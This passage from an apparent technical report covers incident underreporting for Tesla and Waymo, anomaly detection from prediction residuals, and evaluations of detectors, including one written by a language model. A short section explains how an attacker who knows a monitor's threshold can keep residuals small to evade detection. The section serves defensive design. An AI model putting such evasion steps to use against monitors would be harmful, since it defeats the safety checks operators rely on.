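In June 2026 two US senators asked NHTSA to require reporting of mileage, fleet sizes and incidents that do not end in a crash. In their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), they note that Tesla acknowledges the effects of poor connectivity and damaged equipment in its own report. NHTSA has so far moved towards lighter reporting. Its 2025 amendment made reports of less severe crashes monthly and added a property-damage threshold for the mildest crashes of automated vehicles. In May 2026 it sought approval to keep collecting reports for three more years under streamlined requirements.

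### Estimating the events that nobody recorded

Police records also have gaps. Electrek describes a fatal crash in Vinemont, Alabama, in which a Tesla left the highway and struck two trees. Troopers reported a single-vehicle wreck and did not mention driver assistance, but Tesla's data showed that it was engaged at 55 mph.

The overlap between two incomplete sources can indicate how much both have missed. Biologists estimate fish populations this way. They mark and release one catch, then count how many marked fish appear in the next.

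Suppose the truck operator's logs contain 40 collisions, outside cameras caught 25, and 10 appear in both. The logs contain 10 of the 25 collisions that the cameras caught, or 40%. If the logs caught 40% of all the other collisions as well, their 40 must be 40% of the total:

estimated total = (events in logs × events on cameras) / events in both = 40 × 25 / 10 = 100

The logs and cameras together recorded 40 + 25 − 10 = 55 different collisions, which leaves 45 that neither recorded. Event coverage is 40% for the logs alone and 55% for both together.

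The estimate is rough because it rests on only ten shared events. If the overlap had by chance been 7, the estimated total would have been 143, and with an overlap of 13 it would have been 77.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that a collision is equally likely to appear in the logs whether or not a camera caught it. In practice, a hard collision jolts the truck enough to fire a recording trigger and is also easy to spot on video. Suppose there were 200 collisions, half hard and half light, and the sources caught them as follows.

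| Collisions | True number | In logs | On cameras | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 100 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 100 |
| Light | 100 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 100 |
| All, counted together | 200 | 80 | 60 | 32 | 150 |

The combined estimate is 50 collisions too low. Hard collisions make up most of the records in both sources and inflate the overlap, so each source looks more complete than it is. Estimating hard and light collisions separately gives the right answer, though the figure for light ones depends on just two events that both sources recorded. Grouping can't account for events that neither source could ever record, such as a slow scrape in an aisle without cameras. If the sources tend to record the same events, the owner should treat the estimate as a minimum.

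The estimate can also be too high. This happens if the owner installs cameras only where the truck's wireless connection is weak, because the overlap will then be too small. Poor matching also raises the estimate. If inaccurate clocks cause two of the ten matches in the first example to be missed, the estimate rises from 100 to 125.

For Tesla, an estimate from telemetry and police reports could be too low or too high. A violent crash is more likely both to deploy an airbag and to bring the police, which would push the estimate down. But a crash that destroys the antenna brings the police and sends Tesla no data, which would push the estimate up. An analyst would need to separate crashes by severity, and confirm whether the system was engaged in each one, before trusting the result.

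### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Several separate sources recorded Waymo's driverless cars illegally passing stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's own account. The cars have features meant to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

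The first known case came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on too soon. Waymo found it through field monitoring, and the police issued no citation. In October its engineers identified the cause while analysing an increase in such events. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix outside its usual schedule, and it updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. Waymo knew of no collisions related to the behaviour and 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November.

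Outsiders were collecting evidence at the same time. NHTSA opened its investigation in October after a media report about an incident in Atlanta on 22 September, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The first event that field monitoring found happened on the same date, but the recall report doesn't give its location, so the date alone doesn't establish that they were the same event. The Austin school district had documented 19 incidents by late November, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo. One car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to The Robot Report. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reported that by 1 December Austin's count was 20 and Atlanta's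 schools knew of six.

Waymo's 12 are citations that it had linked to one software behaviour over seven weeks, while Austin's 20 are illegal passes of any cause since the start of the school year. The difference therefore does not show that Waymo missed at least eight passes, and Waymo's records may include passes that the school district reported. To estimate the total, an analyst would need the number of passes that field monitoring found and a case-by-case match with the schools' list, and the recall report contains neither. The federal crash reports cannot supply the missing data, because a car that passes a bus without hitting anything does not have to appear in them.

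Outside evidence can add information even when the operator's system has noticed the situation. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one such event. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that had its lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus.

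A monitor that accepted that answer as fact would have found no violation, because the rule applies only to buses with active signals. This result would have been wrong even with a complete log. However, the bus's external cameras, including stop-arm cameras that photograph vehicles failing to stop, did not depend on Waymo's software or its assistant. The event also had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall report, so a monitor built only to catch the earlier prediction error could have missed it.

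Cameras on buses can also catch human drivers and driverless cars in the same way. Besides the Waymo car, five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the bus that morning. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo believed its update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. Footage from the buses would be a fairer basis for that comparison than Waymo's field monitoring, but somebody would still have to count how often each kind of vehicle met a stopped bus and behaved correctly.

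Incidents continued after the update. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo completed the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA did not give the total. Without a total and a measure of exposure, "most" is hard to interpret. If there had been 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after it, 60% would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had fallen from 10 to 3.

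Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March, but this is weak evidence for a similar reason. A citation requires someone to detect the violation, identify the vehicle and pursue the case, and schools are closed for much of the summer. A count of correct stops, recorded by cameras on a known number of buses, would be much stronger evidence.

### Unannounced meals and the insulin pump

Sometimes the missing event is an input that the system has no sensor for. An artificial pancreas measures the glucose level of a patient with type 1 diabetes, predicts it 30 minutes ahead and adjusts the flow of insulin from a pump. It does not detect eating, so the patient has to announce each meal. If the patient forgets, the log shows only a rise in glucose that could have other causes. Counting unannounced meals requires a separate record of when the patient ate.

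In *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations for Safety and Security of AI-Enabled Human-Centric Systems*, Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta (2026) tried to recognise such meals from glucose and insulin readings. They used data from an earlier study of how stress affects glucose, in which patients ate snacks without the usual extra dose of insulin. Twelve patients completed that study, but only five had enough usable snack data. Those five ate 55 snacks in total (11, 11, 18, 7 and 8).

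For each snack, the researchers labelled the period from 30 minutes before it to two hours after it as a meal, and the next two and a half hours as no meal. They converted the relationship between glucose and insulin into greyscale images, 1,555 for each class, and trained a separate neural network for each patient to tell the classes apart. The networks classified 60% to 69% of the test images correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

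The 1,555 images come from far fewer snacks, with about 28 images for each, and Ngabonziza and colleagues do not explain how they got so many from one snack. The system normally adjusts insulin every five minutes, so two and a half hours contain only about 30 steps. Twenty-eight images of that period must share most of their data or be altered copies of one another.

The test result therefore depends on whether images of the same snack appeared in both the training set and the test set. The paper mentions only a "30 percent" split and does not state whether the researchers kept each snack's images together. If they assigned images at random, with 30% for testing, the chance that all 28 images of a given snack went into the test set was 0.3²⁸, which is effectively zero. Nearly every test image would then have had other images of the same snack in the training set. A network could score well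 by recognising snacks it had seen in training, and its accuracy on a new snack would probably be lower than the reported figures, which are already modest.

Setting aside whole snacks would prevent this, but there are few to set aside. For the patient with seven snacks, 30% is only two. The study also covered a narrow range of conditions. Snacks supplied 15% of the day's calories, so the data provide little evidence about a large unannounced dinner, and every no-meal period began two hours after a snack, when its effects might not have worn off. The study's 55 snacks are enough to suggest that glucose and insulin readings contain some trace of an unannounced meal, but not to establish how often a monitor would detect one.

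### Tabulating the conditions

The same mistake is easy to make with the truck, which produces 1,800 records on every trip. One trip on a wet floor yields 1,800 wet-floor records but only one independent example of how such a trip turns out. To measure condition coverage, the owner should count trips and compare the recorded trips with those the truck makes.

Suppose the owner has 1,000 complete traces for building the monitor, none of which contains a violation of the half-metre rule. The last column applies the 3/n rule from the start of this section, assuming that any violation would have appeared in the traces.

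| Floor and load | Trips made in a month | Traces in the records | Violation rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, light | 6,000 | 700 | up to 1 in 233 |
| Dry, heavy | 2,400 | 280 | up to 1 in 93 |
| Wet, light | 540 | 20 | up to 1 in 7 |
| Wet, heavy | 60 | 0 | no limit |

Wet floors account for one trip in 15 but only one trace in 50. Pooling all 1,000 traces would give a reassuring limit of one violation in 333 trips, but that limit would mostly describe dry floors. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a survey, warns that aggregate scores can hide rare failures and scenario-specific weaknesses, and that physical testing is limited by the scenarios, exposure and time it covers.

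The numbers in the second column have to come from sources other than the traces, such as the dispatch schedule and the cleaning roster. If the owner estimated them from traces saved by a hard-braking trigger, conditions that cause hard braking would look more common than they are. Trips for which nobody knows whether the floor was wet need their own row, because counting them as dry would hide the gap that the table is supposed to reveal.

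An empty cell means there is no evidence about that combination, which may still be risky. The owner can cross out a cell if the combination is impossible, for example because the truck cannot lift such a load, and should write down the reason. But the truck made 60 trips a month with heavy loads on wet floors, so the owner cannot cross out that cell.

Filling the cell by extrapolating from its neighbours is risky. At 2 m/s, the truck stops in 2 metres on a dry floor with a light load. If a heavy load alone or a wet floor alone lengthens that to 2.5 metres, adding the two effects predicts 3 metres for both together. But if the combination reduces the truck's deceleration to 0.5 m/s², it needs 4 metres to stop, and an alarm set for 3 metres would come too late.

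Supervised test trips on an empty wet floor are the best remedy. Until the owner has made enough of them, the truck could carry no heavy loads when the floor is wet, or drive at 1 m/s, slow enough to stop within a metre even with the poorer braking. Either restriction works only if the truck or its operator can detect that the floor is wet. A cell with 20 traces needs caution too, because 20 trips without a violation are compatible with an average rate of one violation in seven trips.

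A table of every combination of conditions quickly becomes unmanageable. Ten conditions with three levels each produce 59,049 combinations, more than the truck's trips in six months, so most cells will be empty. Tabulating the conditions two at a time needs only 405 cells and would have exposed the missing wet, heavy trips. It would miss a danger that arises only when three conditions occur together, so the owner should add any larger combinations that engineers have a physical reason to consider dangerous.

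The table also depends on correct labels. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers crashes of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. The system includes a monitor that should detect when visibility has become too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor failed to recognise the conditions or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

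Missing labels like these could leave the glare row of a crash table nearly empty, even if the monitor failed most often in glare. The mileage in that row could also be misleading. Koopman cites reports that Full Self-Driving switches off in sun glare, which would leave human drivers with more of the difficult miles. A fair comparison would need crashes and miles in the same visibility for driving with the system on and with it off, including crashes soon after the system handed over control.

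## Detecting anomalies by comparing predictions with observations

Once the owner knows which conditions the traces represent, the traces can serve as a model of normal driving. Every step in turning them into residuals and alarms involves a choice that affects which faults the monitor will miss.

### From readings to an alarm

Engineers first choose the history window, the stretch of past readings that the predictor receives. A one-second window, or ten records, is enough to show that the warehouse truck is braking, but not that it picked up a heavy load a minute ago. The exact length may matter little, however. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) tested a plain linear forecaster with windows of 16 to 128 steps, and the forecaster's detection scores hardly changed.

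The engineers then fit the predictor to trips on which nothing went wrong. They keep some whole trips back as the calibration set, because residuals from the training trips would make the predictor look too accurate. The predictor should also receive the commands sent to the machine, so that an ordinary commanded stop doesn't produce a large residual. But then, if a faulty controller commands a needless stop and the truck carries it out, the residual is zero.

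In operation, each new record gives one residual per signal. A signal can be a camera image, although the examples here are single numbers. Suppose the truck has a noisier distance sensor than before, whose residuals on healthy trips average zero with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. If these residuals follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of them will exceed a threshold of 15 centimetres in either direction, causing about five false alarms in a healthy trip of 1,800 records.

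Residuals in different units need scaling before the monitor can combine them. If the standard deviation is 0.02 m/s for the speed residual and 5 cm for the distance residual, a speed error of 0.1 m/s (five standard deviations) is more unusual than a distance error of 12 cm (2.4 standard deviations). Many engineers scale by the median absolute deviation instead, because a few extreme values barely affect it.

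The simplest way to combine the scaled residuals is to take the largest, but each added sensor then increases the false alarm rate. With 43 independent signals, at least one residual would exceed three standard deviations in 11% of healthy records. Engineers should therefore set the threshold on the combined score rather than on each signal separately.

A better method uses the fact that some residuals normally rise and fall together. For two scaled residuals a and b with correlation ρ, the Mahalanobis distance D is given by

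D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the truck has two distance sensors whose residuals have a correlation of 0.9. If both read two standard deviations too high, D is 2.1. If one reads two standard deviations too high and the other reads two too low, D is 8.9, although neither sensor alone would cross a threshold of three standard deviations. In *APEX* (2026), a study of wireless networks, a linear forecaster with this score achieved the best F1, 0.94, while the best general-purpose pretrained model reached 0.85. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are real, with recall, the share of anomalies found.

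Smoothing makes small, persistent errors easier to see. A common formula is

new average = 0.8 × old average + 0.2 × latest residual

If the residuals are independent, smoothing reduces their standard deviation from 5 centimetres to 1.7, so the threshold can fall from 15 centimetres to 5 with the same share of false alarms. A fault that shifts every residual by 6 centimetres would cross the old threshold on only about 4% of records, while the smoothed value would typically cross the new one after nine records. But the truck travels 1.8 metres in that time, which shortens the lead time.

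The last step is to choose the threshold. Engineers can take a high percentile of the calibration scores, but the rarer they want false alarms to be, the fewer scores they have to go on. Extreme value theory helps by fitting a curve to the largest scores. In the simplest case, the threshold is

T = u + σ × ln(p/α)

where u is a preliminary threshold, p is the share of scores above it, σ is their average excess over it, and α is the share that should exceed the final threshold. For the truck's sensor, 2% of residuals exceed 11.6 centimetres, by 1.7 centimetres on average. With α at 1%, T is 12.8 centimetres, and with α at 0.1% it is 16.7.

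Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, recalculate such a threshold every month. Each new threshold is 95% the old one and 5% the newly calculated value, and it can't change by more than 5% in a month. This prevents a developing fault from quickly raising the threshold that should catch it, but it also makes the monitor slow to adjust to a legitimate change. If a new floor surface permanently raised the truck's calculated threshold from 12.8 centimetres to 20, the threshold in use would take about 14 months to rise halfway to 20.

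### The 2018 NASA study and what came after it

The best-known use of this method is NASA's spacecraft system. To test it, Hundman and colleagues searched incident reports from the SMAP satellite and the Curiosity rover for problems visible in the telemetry. They collected 105 anomalies from 82 channels, with about half a million values to evaluate. For each channel, they usually trained a network on two days of data and tested it on the next five days, which contained the anomaly. With a history window of 250 values, the predictions were off by 5.9% on average.

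Their threshold adapted to recent errors. The program smoothed the errors, then tried thresholds from 2.5 to 10 standard deviations above the mean. For each one, it calculated how far the mean and standard deviation would fall without the errors above the threshold, and it penalised thresholds that flagged many values or many separate stretches.

A pruning step then removed flagged stretches that did not stand out from ordinary noise. In the paper's illustration, two stretches have peak errors of 0.01396 and 0.01072, and the largest error outside them is 0.00994. The minimum drop from one value to the next is set at 10%. The first stretch remains an anomaly because the second peak is 23% lower. The second is dismissed because the largest error outside the stretches is only 7% lower than its peak.

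The full system found 84 anomalies and raised 12 false alarms, with a precision of 87.5% and a recall of 80.0%. Without pruning, it would have found five more anomalies and raised 81 more false alarms. Recall was 90.3% for anomalies that a simple limit might catch and 69.0% for those that depended on context. The system did worse on the rover than on the satellite, partly because the rover performed activities that did not occur during its short training period.

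Hundman and colleagues acknowledged that the precision was too optimistic. Every test stretch contained an anomaly, which amounts to assuming one per channel every five days, and they excluded channels without anomalies. In operation, healthy channels supply most of the data and so most of the opportunities for false alarms.

Kotowski and colleagues later ran an adapted version on the much larger European Space Agency records. On six channels from the first mission, its precision was 0.999 and its recall 0.424. On the full set of channels, recall rose to 0.870 but precision fell to 0.050. Their measure of precision also penalises flagging long stretches of normal operation. On the second mission's full set, precision was 0.058, while a simple rule based on standard deviations reached 0.203 with slightly higher recall. That mission's data had no clear repeating pattern and included many commanded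 events that the network could not forecast.

Alcarria and colleagues had more success on the same two missions with models that they retrained every month without labels. Precision was 0.852 and recall 0.408 on the first mission, and 0.721 and 0.621 on the second. But they chose a different kind of detector for each mission using statistics from the complete records. An operator starting a new mission would not have them, so the result is probably somewhat optimistic too.

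### What each kind of predictor assumes

Forecasting relies on the recent past largely determining the next reading. Recurrent networks like NASA's process the window of recent readings one step at a time and carry a compact memory forward. Transformers compare all the steps in the window with one another. Both can represent complicated patterns, but a normal event with no earlier sign in the window will still produce a large residual.

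More complicated networks have not reliably worked better. In *LEAP*, Moya-Mota, Aguilera-Martos and colleagues (2026) compare published results on 180 held-out recordings from a curated benchmark, which they chose because older benchmarks contain trivial and mislabelled anomalies. Methods are scored from 0 to 1 on VUS-PR, which combines precision and recall over many thresholds. The best deep forecaster scored 0.41. Principal component analysis (PCA), a much older method that keeps only the main directions in which normal data vary, scored 0.31. The best of three well-known transformer detectors scored 0.18.

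Those three detectors did not simply forecast the next value, so the result is weak evidence against transformers as forecasters. Moya-Mota and colleagues attribute the result to the way the detectors score anomalies. Their own detector, which scored 0.52, supports this explanation. It is also a transformer, but it hides parts of the window, predicts them from the rest, and adds a comparison with stored examples of normal behaviour. Because it uses readings from both sides of each hidden part, a live monitor would have to wait for the later readings.

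Graph models represent each sensor as a point in a network and connect related sensors with lines, on the assumption that these relationships are informative. In *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026) connected channels whose readings were strongly correlated. One of their models learned how much weight to give each connection at a given moment. On all the channels of the first European mission, it achieved a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.63, but on six channels its recall was 0.01. The results suggest that such a model needs many related sensors. They don't show how well it would predict normal behaviour, because Nguyen and colleagues trained it as a classifier on labelled anomalies.

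Reconstruction models, usually autoencoders, compress a stretch of readings and then try to restore it. Using them to detect anomalies relies on the assumption that they will restore only normal data well. Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that this assumption can fail completely.

One of their examples is easy to adapt to the truck. On normal trips, the commanded and measured speeds are nearly equal and range from 0 to 2 m/s. A network can compress each pair into one number and restore it by writing that number twice. If the controller now commands 6 m/s and the truck reaches that speed, the network also restores this pair with zero error, even though the speed is three times the highest in the training data. A simple limit on speed would catch this, so a learned detector should not replace such limits.

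### Pretrained time-series models

Pretrained time-series models are trained on large collections of recordings from many fields, so an engineer could in principle apply one to a new machine without further training. But a model that has learned to continue almost any pattern may also predict an abnormal one accurately, and comparing its predictions with observations would then miss the anomaly.

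Uray, Messineo and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, saw this happen with TimesFM, a pretrained forecaster from Google. They tested it on 51 channels of data from a water treatment plant. The prediction error jumped when an anomaly began, fell to nearly zero while it lasted, and jumped again when it ended. Once the anomaly filled the model's window of 100 readings, it predicted the abnormal behaviour as accurately as normal operation.

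They report an F1 close to zero for this approach, which is puzzling because they chose the threshold that gave the best result on the test data, and random guessing scored 0.218. In their second approach, they gave the model's internal representations to a standard outlier detector, which scored 0.480, while PCA scored 0.833. PCA did well because it compared every reading with one fixed description of normal operation, which a long anomaly could not change. The study covers only one model and one plant.

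Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Normality Constraint Learning*, found a similar weakness in eight pretrained models, whose average VUS-PR scores across ten datasets were between 0.18 and 0.28. Their remedy uses five samples of normal data to find the main patterns in a model's internal features. It then adjusts the features of new data towards those patterns, so that the prediction stays closer to normal even when the machine behaves abnormally. Training takes about two seconds, and the method raised the models' average scores by 41%. For seven of the eight models, however, between 42% and 61% of the gain came from a single dataset, from the same water plant that Uray and colleagues used.

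In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?* (Wen and Chen, 2026), small models fitted to the target machine also did better than a pretrained one. On simulated jet engines, the task was to pick out readings from the last 30 cycles before failure. A small autoencoder scored 0.957 and the pretrained model, MOMENT, scored 0.731, where guessing scores 0.5. MOMENT also took 13.4 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 0.3 for the autoencoder, and its file was 10,000 times larger.

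Pretrained forecasters had the lowest errors on electricity readings from buildings, but their better forecasts did little to improve detection. TimesFM scored 0.724 at recognising artificial faults, against 0.704 for a conventional model, and the conventional model was slightly ahead on another measure. All the models had difficulty detecting sensors stuck at one value, which is unsurprising because a constant is easy to predict. Wen and Chen used small versions of the pretrained models without fine-tuning them, so larger or adapted ones might do better.

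Pretraining specifically for anomaly detection looks more promising. A model in *Towards Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) ranked first in 38 of 64 comparisons with other pretrained models, without any training on the target data, though a simple measure of moving variance was competitive on several datasets. For the truck, a small model fitted to its many ordinary trips is the better starting point. A pretrained forecaster could still help detect sudden changes, since its error rises sharply when they begin, but a fault that develops slowly may not cause such a rise.

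### A sensor that drifts slowly

Suppose the truck is driving at 2 m/s towards a wall 25 metres away when its distance sensor begins to drift. The error grows by 2 centimetres with each record, so the wall seems farther away than it is. The predictor takes the previous reading and subtracts the 20 centimetres the truck travels between records. Since the previous reading already contains all the earlier drift, only the newest 2 centimetres appear in the residual.

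The drift alone therefore never triggers the 15-centimetre threshold. With random noise included, 0.5% of residuals cross it instead of the usual 0.27%, too small a difference to notice during one trip. After 100 records, or ten seconds, the reading is 2 metres wrong. The truck needs an alarm when the gap is 2.9 metres, but by the time the reading falls below that, the true gap is 40 centimetres and the truck has already violated its requirement.

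The remedy is to add up the residuals. Control charts, which factories have long used to detect sustained shifts, work this way. After each record, the monitor updates a total:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + residual − allowance)

An allowance of 0.5 centimetres per record covers small errors in the measured travel, such as from worn wheels. If the monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds 30 centimetres, the drift develops as follows, ignoring random noise.

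| Records since drift began | True gap | Reading | Latest residual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.80 m | 24.82 m | 2 cm | 1.5 cm |
| 10 | 23.00 m | 23.20 m | 2 cm | 15 cm |
| 21 | 20.80 m | 21.22 m | 2 cm | 31.5 cm, alarm |
| 100 | 5.00 m | 7.00 m | 2 cm | 150 cm |

The alarm comes after 2.1 seconds, when the reading is 42 centimetres wrong and the wall is still more than 20 metres away. Sensor noise does not build up in the same way, because a reading that is 5 centimetres too high raises one residual by 5 centimetres and lowers the next by the same amount. A second total with the signs reversed would catch a sensor that drifts in the opposite direction.

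Accumulating residuals works only with a reference that the drifting sensor cannot influence, which here is the 20 centimetres of travel measured from the wheels. A learned forecaster that sees only past distance readings could learn the drift as a trend. It would then predict a fall of 18 centimetres per record, and the residuals would average zero, so adding them up would not reveal the drift.

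The wheels are an imperfect reference because they can slip. A drift of 0.4 centimetres per record would also stay within the allowance and put the reading 40 centimetres off after 100 records. The truck therefore also needs an occasional check against a fixed reference, such as comparing its reading with a known distance of 3 metres whenever it stops at the loading dock.

### PIA: a language model that writes the detector

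The wheel check uses a simple equation from physics, which says that the gap to a fixed wall must shrink by the distance travelled. Such equations assume only that the stated relationship holds, and they can connect a suspect sensor to several others. But an expert normally has to write and adjust them for every plant. Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *PIA*, used a language model to do this work.

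The language model receives a description of the plant and tools for examining its normal data, but no examples of attacks. It proposes relationships, such as one between a pump's flow, its on/off status and the pressure rise across it. Each takes the form

residual = measured quantity − (θ₁ × first input + θ₂ × second input + … + θ₀)

The language model chooses the quantities, and ordinary least squares finds the θ values. The tools fit each relationship to one part of the normal data and test it on another. They report how often it raises false alarms and how well it detects artificial sensor errors. After revising its proposals, the language model submits between 4 and 24 residuals. The finished detector scales and smooths them, then compares the largest with a fixed threshold. It runs without the language model, so engineers can inspect every line of its code.

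The study covers one plant, a benchmark water network called C-Town with 43 signals recorded hourly. The designers had one year of normal data. Two other datasets, of six months and three months, contained seven attacks each. Many of the attackers hid their interference by replaying old sensor readings or shifting the current ones. The table gives the results for the three-month set, averaged over five runs for every method that involves randomness. Average precision summarises the scores over all thresholds.

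| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIA with Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.885 | 0.874 | 0.878 | 0.899 |
| PIA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.862 | 0.640 | 0.731 | 0.729 |
| PCA | 0.904 | 0.349 | 0.504 | 0.713 |
| Autoencoder | 0.880 | 0.329 | 0.478 | 0.664 |
| Recurrent autoencoder | 0.766 | 0.329 | 0.460 | 0.588 |
| Recurrent forecaster | 0.885 | 0.191 | 0.311 | 0.682 |
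| Adversarially trained autoencoder | 0.682 | 0.171 | 0.273 | 0.406 |
| Isolation forest (random splits) | 0.590 | 0.026 | 0.049 | 0.269 |

Most of the advantage is in recall. The baselines often detected the start of an attack but then stopped flagging it, much as TimesFM did at the treatment plant. On four concealed attacks, no baseline kept its alarm on more than 36% of the time, while PIA with Opus kept its alarm on 82% to 99% of the time. In one of these attacks, the replayed pressure readings at one pumping station were no longer consistent with the live readings at a neighbouring station.

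The results for Sonnet are less clear. Its F1 is far above PCA's, but its average precision is only slightly higher, which means that much of its F1 lead depends on the threshold used. Opus is well ahead of PCA on both measures.

Without tools for testing its equations against data, Opus wrote sensible equations that were too loose for this network, and its F1 fell by 0.28. The plant description mattered less. With anonymous signal names and a one-sentence description, Opus still reached an F1 of 0.858, although its alarms identified the attacked component less reliably. This makes it less likely that Opus succeeded by remembering the benchmark, which has been public since 2018, but doesn't rule it out.

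Designing a detector with Opus took a little over three minutes on average, and the detector could check three months of data in 33 milliseconds. The study did not test the effect of changes to the plant, such as a replaced pump. After such a change, a previously correct equation could produce false alarms until someone noticed and had it rewritten. Trials at other plants, with faster processes and real faults, would show whether the approach works beyond C-Town.

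### Attackers who keep the residuals small

PIA also missed most of one attack, in which the attacker changed a tank's level reading on its way to the controller. The level that the monitor received stayed within its normal range. PIA's alarm was on for 19% of the attack, and no baseline's alarm was on for more than 23%. With a record of the value that reached the controller, the monitor could have compared the two readings.

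If the truck's monitor checks each residual separately, an attacker who knows the threshold and controls the distance sensor can add 14 centimetres to the error with every record. Without noise, no residual reaches 15 centimetres, yet the reading is 1.4 metres wrong after one second. Checking the accumulated total instead would raise an alarm on the third record. To avoid that alarm for long, the attacker would have to keep the average change in the error within the allowance of 0.5 centimetres per record, or 50 centimetres every ten seconds. A smaller allowance would force the attacker to add error more slowly, but would cause more false alarms when the wheels slip.

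Overlapping equations make the attacker's task even harder, because someone who forges a tank level must also forge the connected flows and pressures, and then the readings connected to those. This protection depends on the readings travelling by separate routes. If they all pass through one compromised computer, the attacker can forge a complete and consistent set. The C-Town attacks also predate PIA, so nobody designed them to evade it, and a fair test would give the attackers its equations.

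### Faults in the training data and rare normal operation

All these detectors depend on training data that are mostly normal. Suppose a brake dragged on 5% of the truck's training trips and nobody noticed. A flexible predictor could learn to recognise the drag from the first second of a trip and predict the slower movement correctly. The residuals would then be small whenever the brake dragged again. Bouman and Heskes review several studies in which autoencoders easily reconstructed anomalies in their training data.

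Alcarria and colleagues remove extreme values before each monthly training run. This works for brief, large errors, but the readings from a mildly dragging brake may not be extreme enough to be removed. Filtering might well also discard legitimate data from trips with heavy loads on wet floors, because they account for only 60 of the truck's 9,000 monthly trips. The owner should check what the filter removes and use maintenance records to exclude whole trips with known faults.

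If rare but normal behavior is missing from the training data, it will cause false alarms. The predictor can use commands to anticipate some of this behavior, such as the satellites' planned resets, but it needs enough detail about each command. The NASA system's input included only which module a command involved and whether the command was sent or received, not its purpose. Hundman and colleagues suggested adding that information and training on past periods with similar planned activities.

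They also set a minimum anomaly score for channels that raised too many alarms. If the truck's residuals regularly reached 20 centimetres during docking, the owner could ignore anything smaller. The monitor would then miss real faults that produced residuals below that threshold, so the exception should apply only during docking.

Another remedy is to compare each trip with the ones most like it. Suppose a detector measures how much trips differ, and typical dry trips are 2 units from their nearest neighbours, while typical wet trips, which are rarer, are 6 units from theirs. A fixed limit of 4 would flag normal wet trips. Dividing each trip's distance by the distance typical of its neighbours gives a normal wet trip a score of 1, while a trip 6 units from a group of dry ones scores 3. Moya-Mota and colleagues use a correction of this kind, and Alcarria and colleagues use a related one for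 the second satellite mission, after grouping the data into operating modes.

The correction needs at least a few examples of each mode. The truck's records contain 20 trips on wet floors with light loads, which may be enough for a rough comparison, but none on wet floors with heavy loads. A large residual on a trip with a heavy load and a wet floor could mean that the brakes are failing, or only that the predictor has no data on how the truck moves in those conditions.

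## Warning of a violation before it happens

To warn the truck about the abandoned pallet, the monitor has to check its forecasts directly against the half-metre rule, because the residuals stay at zero until the crash. Engineers must therefore write the rule in a form that a program can evaluate, and they must know how large the forecast errors tend to be.

### Turning a requirement into a number

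Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. A formula starts from simple comparisons, such as gap ≥ 0.5, and combines them with "not", "and" and operators that carry a time window, such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In this language, "stay at least 0.5 m from obstacles for the next 5 seconds" becomes

always[0, 5] (gap ≥ 0.5)

Each formula also has a robustness value, which is positive if a trace satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it. For a single comparison, the robustness is the margin, here gap − 0.5. "Always" takes the smallest margin in the window and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "not" reverses the sign. The truck's requirement therefore has

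robustness = smallest value of (gap − 0.5) over the next 5 seconds

Suppose the truck is 5.8 metres from a rack. It drives on at 2 m/s for 1.5 seconds, then brakes at 1 m/s² and stops with a gap of 0.8 metres, so the robustness is 0.3 metres. If it brakes 0.2 seconds later, the gap is 0.4 metres and the robustness is −0.1 metres.

Cairoli and colleagues explain that this number measures how much the signal could be disturbed without changing the verdict. In the first case, an error of less than 30 centimetres in the gap could not turn compliance into a violation. They also describe a version measured in time, which shows how far events could shift without changing the verdict.

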